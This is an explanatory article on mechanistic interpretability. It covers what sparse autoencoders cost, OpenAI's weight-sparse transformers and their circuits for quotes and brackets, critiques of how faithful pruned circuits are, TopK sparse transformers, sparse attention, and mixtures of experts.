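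This version was less random than it sounds, because training could still move every direction a long way towards something meaningful. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 58% and the score for changing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, but probing scores hardly fell. The experiments therefore discredit probing scores more than SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on the method.

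Explained variance can also be high when an SAE has captured very little. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in several middle layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, a single direction accounts for over 90% of the variance. An SAE that captured only this direction would score above 0.9. In untrained copies of the model, the largest direction accounts for only about 4%. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found that TopK SAEs explain about the same share of variance in the trained and untrained versions of a smaller Pythia model, so a high score is weak evidence that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned.

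### What the second network costs

SAEs serve only interpretability. They add to the language model's computation without reducing it. In the dictionary of 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, only 0.2% are active at a time, but the encoder has to compute all of them, which takes about 170 million multiplications per token. The decoder uses only the active latents and needs about 370,000. Applying an SAE of this size to all 26 layers would take 4.4 billion multiplications per token, compared with roughly 2.6 billion for the model itself.

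Training also takes extra compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE, and Gao and colleagues trained their largest on 40 billion tokens. Cross-layer transcoders need far more compute, because each layer's latents need a separate set of directions for every later layer. Barez and colleagues put the figure for Gemma-2-9B at about 3,844 hours on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. With 32 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, a full set of transcoders for a model of that size would have about 390 billion weights, more than 40 times as many as the model itself.

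## Language models trained with sparse weights so that their circuits can be read

A sparse autoencoder leaves the language model dense, so researchers studying the model have to rely on the autoencoder's description of it. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained sparse language models, transformers in which nearly every weight is zero. They object that dictionary methods, such as sparse autoencoders, get readable circuits by packing complicated, only partly understood computations into each unit, so the circuits may reflect the method as well as the model.

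In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao distinguishes activation sparsity from circuit sparsity, in which most features are unconnected to most others. A dictionary of rarely active latents can still have small connections between almost every pair, because two directions are almost never at exact right angles. Weight sparsity removes these connections if the neurons and the numbers in the residual stream are the features.

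There is some reason to expect that training with sparse weights will make a model's circuits readable. If a model spreads the concept "inside a quotation" over ten numbers in the residual stream, a neuron needs ten connections to read it fully. When each neuron has only a few connections, the model does better if it keeps the concept in one number.

### Training with one weight in a thousand

The models follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code generated by larger OpenAI models.

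1. The training algorithm updates every weight in the usual way, including weights that are currently zero.
2. In each matrix, it keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.
3. During the first half of training, that fraction shrinks steadily from all of the weights to a target. In the sparsest models, the target is about one weight in 1,000.

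Suppose a matrix may keep only two nonzero weights, currently 0.50 and 0.10. The next update changes them to 0.49 and 0.08 and moves a third weight from 0 to 0.09. The third weight is now larger than the second and replaces it. The pattern of connections can therefore keep changing, as in RigL, but this method calculates a gradient for every missing connection at every step. Gao and colleagues also tried a penalty that approximates L0, but it gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

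These models' activations are also sparse, though much less so than their weights. At several points in each layer, the model keeps the quarter of the activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but too much made it worse. Sparser weights also concentrated the residual stream in fewer large values, although no sparsity constraint applies to the stream directly.

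The model includes a deliberately dense table, with a row for each of the 2,048 possible current tokens and a column for each possible next token. The model adds the current token's row to its final scores. Without the table, the sparse weights would have to store which tokens commonly follow which. The table has about 4 million entries, but a person can read each one as a simple statement about a pair of tokens.

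Gao and colleagues required every neuron to have at least four nonzero weights, to avoid dead neurons. This raised the loss and may have kept useless neurons alive, and they aren't sure they would do it again.

### Cutting a model down to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks to test whether sparse training had made the models easier to interpret. In each, the model reads some Python code and has to choose between two next tokens. In one task, it chooses whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, a variable starts as either a set or a string, and the model has to predict whether ".add" or "+=" follows its name later. In others, the model decides whether a line needs a colon, or judges from a file's name whether a program should open it for reading or writing.

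For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They divided the model into nodes, each of which is one neuron, one number inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a number in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit, a neuron that reads one number and writes one, has three nodes and two edges.

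The pruning method gives every node an adjustable number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise the method freezes the node at its average activation over the training data, which is called mean ablation. It adjusts these numbers to minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets how strongly the method favours small circuits. A switch that is either on or off has no slope to train on, so the method uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve in its place. It then adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit reaches a chosen loss, usually 0.15. At that loss, the circuit gives the correct token a probability of about 86%.

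This search finds much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their estimated effect on the loss, but it takes trial and error, with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. After pruning, Gao and colleagues rescale the circuit's final scores because its confidence is often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this rescaling is justified in general.

Gao and colleagues mainly measure interpretability by the number of edges in the circuit, averaged over the 20 tasks. By this measure, circuits in sparse models were 16-fold smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. The circuits were also necessary, since ablating only the circuit made the model much worse at the task.

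Counting edges somewhat favours sparse models. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense circuit has 100 edges because no weight is zero. Pruning Zhang's image classifiers cut the number of weights in their circuits to a ninth but did not reduce the number of nodes, so a 16-fold difference in edges could come with a much smaller difference in nodes. Fewer edges are still an advantage, since understanding a circuit fully means accounting for every edge.

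### The effects of density and width

Making a model sparser at the same width gives it smaller circuits but a higher loss. Gao and colleagues could therefore balance capability against interpretability by adjusting the sparsity.

A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. Doubling the width gives each matrix four times as many entries, so the density falls to a quarter and the average neuron has half as many connections. Gao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater freedom to choose where the connections go.

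Sparse-weight models were hard to keep interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny for a language model. Training them longer lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

Circuit size is also only one measure of interpretability. Some nodes carry information in how strongly they activate, so an explanation of only when they are active is incomplete. Gao and colleagues tested this by restricting every node in a circuit to two values and measuring how much performance on the task fell. Performance tended to fall less in wider models with the same number of nonzero weights, though the results were noisy. At a given width, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, but their performance generally fell more, which means their nodes were harder to treat as on/off signals.

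### The circuit that closes a quotation

The researchers picked three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day examining each by hand. The clearest circuit, which chooses the closing quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The circuit's two neurons are both in the first MLP layer. One detects any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer then copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

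The head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, which sets how much attention each one gets, and adds up their values in those proportions. Here the query is nearly constant, the key comes from the neuron that detects a quotation, and the value comes from the neuron that records its type. Suppose multiplying the query by the key gives 6 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The opening mark then gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or 95%, of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens have values of 0, the head outputs about +0.95 or −0.95. The model uses the sign to predict the matching mark.

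Gao and colleagues checked that the query can be treated as constant. Replacing it with a fixed number throughout the training data raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero did.

The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges connected to its two neurons and the parts of the head it uses. The researchers hope that someone could find a circuit like this by following its edges, without first choosing a task. However, the other 32 edges may serve other purposes, and only some of the circuit's nodes had exactly the same meaning across all the training data.

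### A prediction from the bracket circuit

A second circuit closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. Gao and colleagues describe three steps in this circuit.

- **Detecting.** The model marks every opening square bracket with a value inside an attention head.
- **Averaging.** The head's query is almost zero, so it gives all tokens about the same attention. Its output is the average of the bracket values, which the model uses as a measure of nesting depth.
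- **Thresholding.** Another attention head compares this depth with a learned constant and responds only if the depth is large enough.

An average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose each opening bracket has a value of 1, all other tokens have a value of 0, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens has an average of 0.2, which is above the threshold, so the model correctly closes it with two brackets. A flat list with one opening bracket among ten tokens has an average of 0.1, which is below the threshold, so the model correctly closes it with one. But if the nested list has 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly close it with one bracket.

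The full, unpruned model did make this mistake on long nested lists, and its errors varied with the size of the number that represents depth. The circuit also implies that an unmatched opening bracket earlier in the text should make the model treat a flat list as nested. Gao and colleagues put one in a code comment, and the model closed the flat list with two brackets.

The researchers used the mechanism to predict errors that they might not have thought to look for. This meets the standard of Sharkey and colleagues and is stronger evidence than a small circuit alone. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the failure is not specific to sparse training, although the dense models may count brackets in a different way.

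The bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the quotation circuit. Its simplified form has seven nodes and four edges, but its six main components have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The simplification also leaves out 11 attention components and 48 neurons with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled two activations to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition.

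A third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns the variable a value. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type. The components of this circuit have 100 edges to the rest of the network, and the explanation is partial. The researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace this circuit or the bracket circuit without examples from the task.

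### Bridges to dense models

People mostly use dense models, so a readable sparse model is more useful if it also explains a dense one. Gao and colleagues tried to link the two by training a sparse model together with bridges to an existing dense model, one before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back. A bridge therefore resembles a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the activations of a working language model.

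Training reduces the translation errors in both directions. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of mixed models, which start with the layers of one model, cross a bridge and finish with the layers of the other. A four-layer transformer has eight attention and MLP layers, so choosing the sparse or dense version of each would give 256 mixtures. Gao and colleagues train only on mixtures that switch between models once.

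They tested the bridges by editing the dense model. They first found a number in the sparse model's residual stream that indicates the type of quotation mark, and calculated how it would change if a double mark became a single one. They then translated that change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, for a number that indicates whether a line should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

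These are two hand-picked examples in small models, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary. They show that the bridges can find directions that affect the dense model's behavior. Simpler methods such as difference-in-means can do this too, so the edits don't establish that the dense model uses the same circuit. A more general comparison gives encouraging but indirect evidence. Sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models with different random initializations do.

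### Why frontier models are unlikely to use this method

Sparse-weight models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because GPUs handle scattered zeros inefficiently. Gao and colleagues argue that even special hardware could not close the gap entirely, because a chip that can connect any weight to any input needs extra space for wiring, which leaves less for arithmetic.

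For each matrix, a training step needs one multiplication to compute the layer's outputs, another to pass the error signal back and a third to compute the gradients of the weights. In a dense model, the three take about equal amounts of arithmetic. Sparse weights can reduce the arithmetic in the first two, but the third multiplies activations by error signals, and the method computes it for every weight so that missing connections can return. Even if sparse weights eliminated the first two, training would be at most three times as fast. Training also begins with a fully dense model, and many neurons stop activating along the way.

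Unlike most earlier work on pruning, this method greatly increases computation for the sake of interpretability. The researchers did not try hard to limit the increase, and they say they gave up some possible speed so that they could try new ideas quickly.

Gao and colleagues conclude that this method is unlikely ever to produce frontier models. Gao hopes to scale it up to a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which could help researchers develop a general theory of how such systems work. Researchers might then look for the same patterns in larger dense models. They also plan to use bridges to study a dense model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception or refusals. Even then, the circuits for complex behaviour might be too large to interpret without automated tools, and Gao and colleagues concede that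 capable models may do some things in ways that can't be described simply.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise names two ways to reduce the extra computation: extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models, or training interpretable models more efficiently. Gao's post on the kinds of sparsity describes having to train a special model as a drawback, which the researchers accept because the resulting circuits are so clean. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) also name the extra computation as a problem with both sparse training and dictionary methods, and they look for circuits in already trained dense models.

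### Circuits that pruning can create

A small circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment and found reasons to doubt that it does. Drori trained two-layer models on simple English stories, keeping between one in 64 and one in 500 weights nonzero, and compared them with a dense model. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark.

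The main result mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so the advantage of sparse models does not come only from counting edges.

Drori then tested a nonsense version of the first pronoun task. After a prompt such as "when leo went to the woods", the correct next word was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet pruning found circuits of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about ten nodes.

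This is possible because the number of candidate circuits is so large. A model with 10,000 nodes contains about 10⁸⁷ different sets of 30 nodes. Pruning searches for a set that gives the right answers, and it may find one that does so only because all the other nodes are switched off. Drori cites earlier research in which similar methods found working image classifiers inside networks with random weights.

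The circuits for the real tasks had similar problems. In one, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence, but in the full model it focused on the name. The circuit still worked because it kept only values close to zero everywhere except at names. In another, a node that was negative for female names in the circuit was positive for male names in the full model. Anyone who labelled these nodes from the pruned circuit would have described the full model incorrectly.

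The most serious failure was that many pruned circuits didn't behave like the full model on new inputs. In a sentence such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned a model using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can get these right by choosing either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. When both people have the same gender, only the first method works. The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they were the same, so it can't have relied mainly on the second method. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were wrong almost every time when the genders were the same.

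Layer normalisation causes part of the problem by amplifying the few nodes that remain after pruning, as Zhang found in image classifiers. When Drori fixed the normalisation at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another.

Drori says that these results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. They also apply less directly to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set ablated nodes to zero instead of their average. Drori chose zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful. With mean ablation, however, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes.

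Gao and colleagues don't claim their circuits are perfectly faithful either. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces a node's activation with its activation on another input that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct. For example, if a node only records that a quotation began with a double quotation mark, its activation on any other such quotation should work equally well. The OpenAI circuits pass this test for some tasks but not all. Barez and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, and warn that researchers often check more carefully whether people can understand an explanation than whether it is true of the model.

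Drori's findings cast more doubt on the 16-fold figure than on the explanations of individual circuits. The bracket circuit predicted errors in the full model, so it must have captured something the full model does. But the 16-fold figure is an average over many automatically pruned circuits, only three of which researchers examined by hand. Faithful circuits might be larger in both kinds of model, and nobody knows whether the ratio would stay the same. Drori suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and repeating the comparison.

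One reader of the post, who had seen similar failures when pruning with parameter decomposition, proposed a stricter version of the method. An adversarial algorithm would choose which discarded nodes to ablate and which to leave on, searching for the combination that harms the circuit most. A circuit that works only when all the discarded nodes are ablated would then fail.

### Explaining one weight at a time

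Another way to avoid unfaithful circuits is to study the whole model without pruning it. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this by examining when individual weights matter. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models: OpenAI's Python model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on varied text.

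Drori's post lists separate sparse and dense models, linked only by bridges that Drori trained alongside the sparse models and then never used. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe this work as a hybrid that couples a sparse core for reasoning to a dense output layer and gets a better trade-off than fully sparse training, but the post doesn't describe such a design. When they report their results, they too treat the models as separate, so the scores compare sparse weights with dense ones and are not evidence about a hybrid.

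The researchers set each weight to zero in turn and recorded the passages where predictions changed most. They gave these passages to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions as possible descriptions of when the weight matters. One function returns "true" if the current token is "import" or "from".

They scored each function by switching the weight back on only where the function returns "true". Recovery is the share of the lost performance that this restores. They then did the reverse, switching the weight on only where the function returns "false", and called the share restored the inverse. The score is

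min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.001. If switching it on only at "import" and "from" brings the loss back to within 0.0001 of normal, recovery is 0.9. If switching it on everywhere else removes 0.0001 of the increase, the inverse is 0.1. The score is then 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and returns "true" for no more than half of all tokens. The limit on tokens rules out a function that is always "true", which would have perfect recovery without explaining anything. A function that is "true" for a random half of the tokens would score about 0.5.

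The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test, "Ten new samples", requires a function's average score over ten new samples of text to pass reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
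| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The ratio between the pass rates of sparse and dense models grows as the test gets stricter. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they learned from the same stories, and the sparse model's weights passed the strictest test about six times as often as the dense model's. An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which matches the results of the test on one new sample. The abstract of the later version gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of the three columns.

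Using a different language model to write the functions also changed the percentages by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

Some of the difference arises because dense models spread each computation over many weights, so removing one seldom changes much, and small effects are hard to tell from noise. The dense models had few or no weights with a large effect on the loss, while about a quarter of such weights in the sparse models passed the strictest test. The study supports the idea that sparse training concentrates recognisable functions in single weights, but it doesn't show that dense models would remain unreadable if described in units other than single weights.

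A neuron's weights can also show details that its label omits. One neuron in OpenAI's model fires on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, several of which respond to numbers of a particular length, such as one, two or three digits. A neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech. Some of its weights turn it on for words such as "whispered" and "shouted", and others turn it off for "thought" and "believed".

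The method explains when a weight matters but not what it computes, and it can miss weights whose role takes longer to describe. For one weight in the quotation circuit, the best function of the current token alone scored −0.98, because a quotation mark by itself doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the function could also use up to eight earlier tokens. Functions of a few nearby tokens also can't easily express ideas like "this phrase refers to a person", so some of the weights that failed may have a clear purpose.

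Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but this majority includes the weights that are zero, which need none. If 99% of a model's weights are zero and 15% of the rest pass the test, 99.15% of its parameters count as explained, even though 85% of the nonzero weights fail the test.

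## Sparse activations, attention and experts designed to be read

The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues give each neuron few connections but leave a quarter of the activations nonzero. The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues instead keeps the weights dense and makes the activations sparse, using a TopK rule in every MLP layer to set all but K neurons to zero for each token. With so few neurons active at once, they can't each contribute a little to everything, so training should push each neuron towards a single function.

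Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions of a five-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. They combined seven widths with five settings of K. The width multiplier M ran from 1 to 64, which gives 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer. K was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited, and the unlimited setting is an ordinary dense model. Every 1,000 training steps they gave new random weights to neurons that almost never fired.

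One version, with M = 32 and K = 8, was studied closely. It scored 0.866 on AutoInterp, while a dense model of equal loss scored 0.605 and one of equal width scored 0.667. Each score comes from 100 randomly chosen neurons, and the sparse model's 95% confidence interval (0.82 to 0.91) doesn't overlap with those of the dense models, which reach at most 0.72. However, all 35 models share one random seed, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs with different seeds.

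AutoInterp also gives the most weight to strong responses, because it picks test passages in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires on them. One neuron in the fourth layer fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". At about a tenth of that strength, it also fires on "It" in a sentence about the foolishness of throwing a telephone away. Elhage and colleagues worried about such weak responses in SoLU too. TopK at least removes the faintest ones.

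### How much width sparsity costs

Allowing fewer neurons to fire raises the loss, and widening the layer lowers it. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of their grid:

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Cutting K from 64 to 8, a factor of 8, multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or 1.032. To cancel that increase, M has to grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3. Using the ends of the confidence intervals for the two exponents gives a range of 1.9 to 3.0 for this growth factor.

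The seemingly small factor of 2.3 applies to a model that was already sparse. With M = 32 and K = 64, less than 1% of the neurons can fire. The main sparse model compares less favorably with dense models, since it needs eight times as many neurons as the dense model of equal loss, which has M = 4.

The formula fits well overall, with an R² of 0.944, but K has a small enough effect that modest errors matter. For M = 32 and K = 8, the formula predicts a loss of 1.441, but the actual loss was 1.466. This error of 0.025 is more than half of the 0.044 change in loss that the formula predicts from cutting K from 64 to 8 at this width.

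There are several reasons to doubt that the same exponents would hold for a large language model. Korznikov and colleagues varied only M and K, so the formula doesn't cover changes in the number of layers, the size of the residual stream or the text. It also implies that a wide enough model could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, which is impossible because some next words are unpredictable, so the trend must flatten at some point. Extra width may be wasted even before then, since with K = 8 the share of dead neurons rose from 3.5% at M = 32 to 22.9% at M = 64. A contract or a computer program might also need more than eight neurons per layer to describe each token, because it may involve more ideas at once than a sentence in a children's story.

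The formula also predicts only loss. Korznikov and colleagues give an AutoInterp score for just one of their sparse settings, so we can't tell whether K = 8 is much more readable than K = 64, or whether the model would stay readable if it were widened further. They are encouraged by mixtures of experts, which often widen their layers by a factor of 8 to 64 without a matching rise in computation. But the Sparse Transformer has no router, so it must compute every neuron.

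### Circuits of a dozen neurons

Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on that probability and added them to a circuit until it reproduced at least 95% of the probability, which took eleven neurons. Some respond to words such as "something", others to a character's hunger, and those in the later layers promote verbs and "eat" itself. When they forced a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

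They repeated the search on 15 more prompts, each of which the model completed with at least 80% probability. With at most 50 neurons each, 15 of the 16 circuits reached the 95% mark, with a median size of 12 neurons.

Only eight MLP neurons per layer can fire on each token, or 40 across the five layers. If each word of the ten-word prompt about Jack is one token, at most 400 of the model's 40,960 MLP neurons fire. TopK therefore rules out most neurons before the search begins, so the reduction to 12 is less remarkable than the total suggests. This sparsity helps anyone reading the model. It also makes zero ablation less artificial than it was in Drori's experiments, since nearly every neuron here is usually at zero.

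Some of the circuits were sufficient without being necessary. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons reproduced 96% of the probability of "mirror", yet removing them left 90% of it. The model must have other ways to predict the word, which a person who read only the small circuit would miss. For the prompt about Jack, however, removing the 11 neurons cut the probability of "eat" to a fifth, while removing 11 random ones changed almost nothing. Korznikov and colleagues report circuit sizes only for the sparse model, so their results don't show how much larger the circuits of a comparable dense model would be.

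### Testing dictionaries against known neurons

A model with clear neurons can be used to test methods that search dense models for features. The output of the Sparse Transformer's MLP layer is exactly a sum of eight known directions, each multiplied by a positive number. A sparse autoencoder assumes that activations have this form, but an ordinary language model has no known directions to check its results against.

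Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third layer, giving each the correct number of latents (8,192) and the correct K. The transcoder had the harder task, because it had to produce the layer's output from its input alone. For each real neuron, they then found the latent whose output direction was closest.

The transcoder's error was about a quarter of the SAE's. Its closest directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the real ones, against 0.465 for the SAE. A dictionary of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would get roughly 0.24, because one of so many is bound to land fairly close. The SAE had therefore learned something about the neurons but was far from recovering them, although a perfect solution was available.

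The transcoder has the same form as the layer it imitates, which might have given it an unfair advantage. But it kept its lead when the researchers changed K to 4 or 16 and when they tried two other sparsity rules. This supports using transcoders rather than SAEs to study MLP layers. A cosine of 0.709 is still an angle of about 45 degrees, so the transcoder's latents are approximations too.

Korznikov and colleagues also used this layer to test superposition on real text. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical dense neuron responded to. One dense neuron combined four unrelated functions, including promoting body parts after "own" and expressions of time after "upon". The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about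 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairings.

The superposition hypothesis predicts this result, and the features were learned from language rather than chosen by the experimenters. But the dense layer learned only to copy a sparse one. The experiment shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons, but not whether dense language models acquire theirs the same way.

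### Cutting the links between tokens

The circuits of the Sparse Transformer contain only MLP neurons. The attention heads that carry information from "hungry" to the end of the sentence remain dense. Other research makes the attention itself sparse, so that each token receives information from very few others.

The method began outside language. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, trained transformers to predict how objects in a scene will move, with one token per object. An ordinary attention head gives every object some weight, even those that have no influence. Lei and colleagues added a gate to each link, which is open with probability

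1 / (1 + e^(−q·k))

where q is the query of the token that receives information and k is the key of the token that sends it. If q·k is 3, the gate is open 95% of the time, and if it is −3, 5% of the time. A closed gate sets the link's contribution to exactly zero.

Training then minimises

expected number of open links + λ × (loss − target)

and adjusts λ as it goes. While the loss is above the target, λ grows and accuracy takes priority. Once the loss falls below the target, λ shrinks and the model closes more gates. The researchers choose how much accuracy to protect, and the method removes as many links as it can within that limit.

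Two of the test environments were simulations, so Lei and colleagues knew which objects affected each other. The table compares the sparse model with a dense transformer. "Wrong links" is the number of links that must be added or removed to get the correct set.

| Environment | Error, sparse | Error, dense | Wrong links, sparse | Wrong links, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong with altered rules | 8.60 | 8.83 | 1.51 | 6.37 |
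| Simulated physics puzzles | 246.6 | 265.5 | 1.17 | 6.29 |
| Recorded road traffic | 0.52 | 0.51 | 6.84 | 10.6 |

Sparsity made the links fewer and more accurate without making predictions much worse. The links were more accurate even though the researchers chose the attention threshold that gave the dense model its best match to the true links. For traffic, the correct links are human judgements, which the researchers describe as subjective. In all three cases each token stood for a separate object, which makes a link much easier to interpret than in a language model, where a token's representation can contain information from the whole sentence.

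*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, by Draye, Lei and colleagues, applies the method to language models already trained in the ordinary way. The gates can be added to these models without changing the rest of their design. Draye and colleagues continued training GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, until only 0.22% of its attention links remained, and OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion, until 0.44% remained. When a GPT-2 head reads 64 tokens, it has 2,080 possible links, because each token can attend to itself and to earlier ones, so 0.22% is about five links.

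The target losses were slightly higher than the original ones, although according to their abstract the models keep their original loss. The target was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25, which makes perplexity about 2% and 4% worse. OLMo largely kept its scores on standard tests. In a preliminary check on a billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, the sparse model retrieved facts from long texts as well as a dense one.

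An ordinary head has to put all its attention somewhere, even when no earlier token is relevant, and in GPT-2 it often goes to the first token. A gated head can close every link and contribute nothing. In the sparse GPT-2, the first token received almost no attention from the sixth layer on.

### What sparse attention did to circuits

Draye and colleagues measured a circuit's size by counting the heads or links needed to explain 90% of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, the count fell from 61 heads in the original model to 9 in the sparse one. On tasks such as working out which of two people receives a gift, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

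The number of heads in a circuit is more informative than the number of links. The sparse GPT-2 had about 450 times fewer links overall, so a circuit with 97 times fewer takes up a larger share of those that remain. Zhang's pruned image classifiers raised the same problem. The sparse GPT-2's circuits also had fewer heads, though the reduction was much smaller than for links.

Sparse attention also makes connections between features easier to trace. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and traced how features for "large" lead to the answer "small" after "The opposite of 'large' is". Five heads carried 80% of the effect in the sparse model, compared with more than 40 in the dense one. The calculation for each prompt took minutes instead of hours, because closed links have no effect to compute.

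However, these circuits belong to a new model and only partly match those of the original. On two tasks, the most important heads in the dense and sparse versions of GPT-2 overlapped by 40% to 50%. Individual links overlapped by only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% when heads were matched at random. Draye and colleagues accept this because they aim to reorganise the computation. Someone who wants to know how the original OLMo works would learn little for certain from the sparse version, but could use the sparse version instead.

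That choice requires less compute than weight-sparse training. The additional training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo on a single H100 GPU. It doesn't make the model faster, because the program still computes the gates for every pair of tokens. It also doesn't make the MLP neurons easier to interpret, so the researchers needed transcoders to find features for the heads to connect.

### Whether experts are easier to read

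A mixture of experts already runs only a small part of each layer, and does so at a larger scale than any of these designs has reached. If the experts specialised in recognisable topics, or if their neurons were easier to interpret than those of dense models, large companies would already be getting some interpretability as a side effect.

Routing alone does little to make individual neurons represent separate features. Suppose a layer of 8,192 neurons is split into 64 experts of 128 neurons each, and the router picks one expert per token. Only 1.6% of the layer's neurons can fire for that token, but all 128 neurons in the chosen expert can fire together, so features can be spread across them as in a small dense layer. The Sparse Transformer, with a layer of the same width, allows only eight neurons to fire together.

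Korznikov and colleagues claim that the active units of such models remain polysemantic, citing *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Guo and colleagues found that the penalty normally used to spread tokens evenly makes experts overlap in what they process, and they added training terms to pull the experts apart. This is good evidence that experts specialise less than people might hope, but the paper is mainly about whole experts, so it is weaker evidence about neurons.

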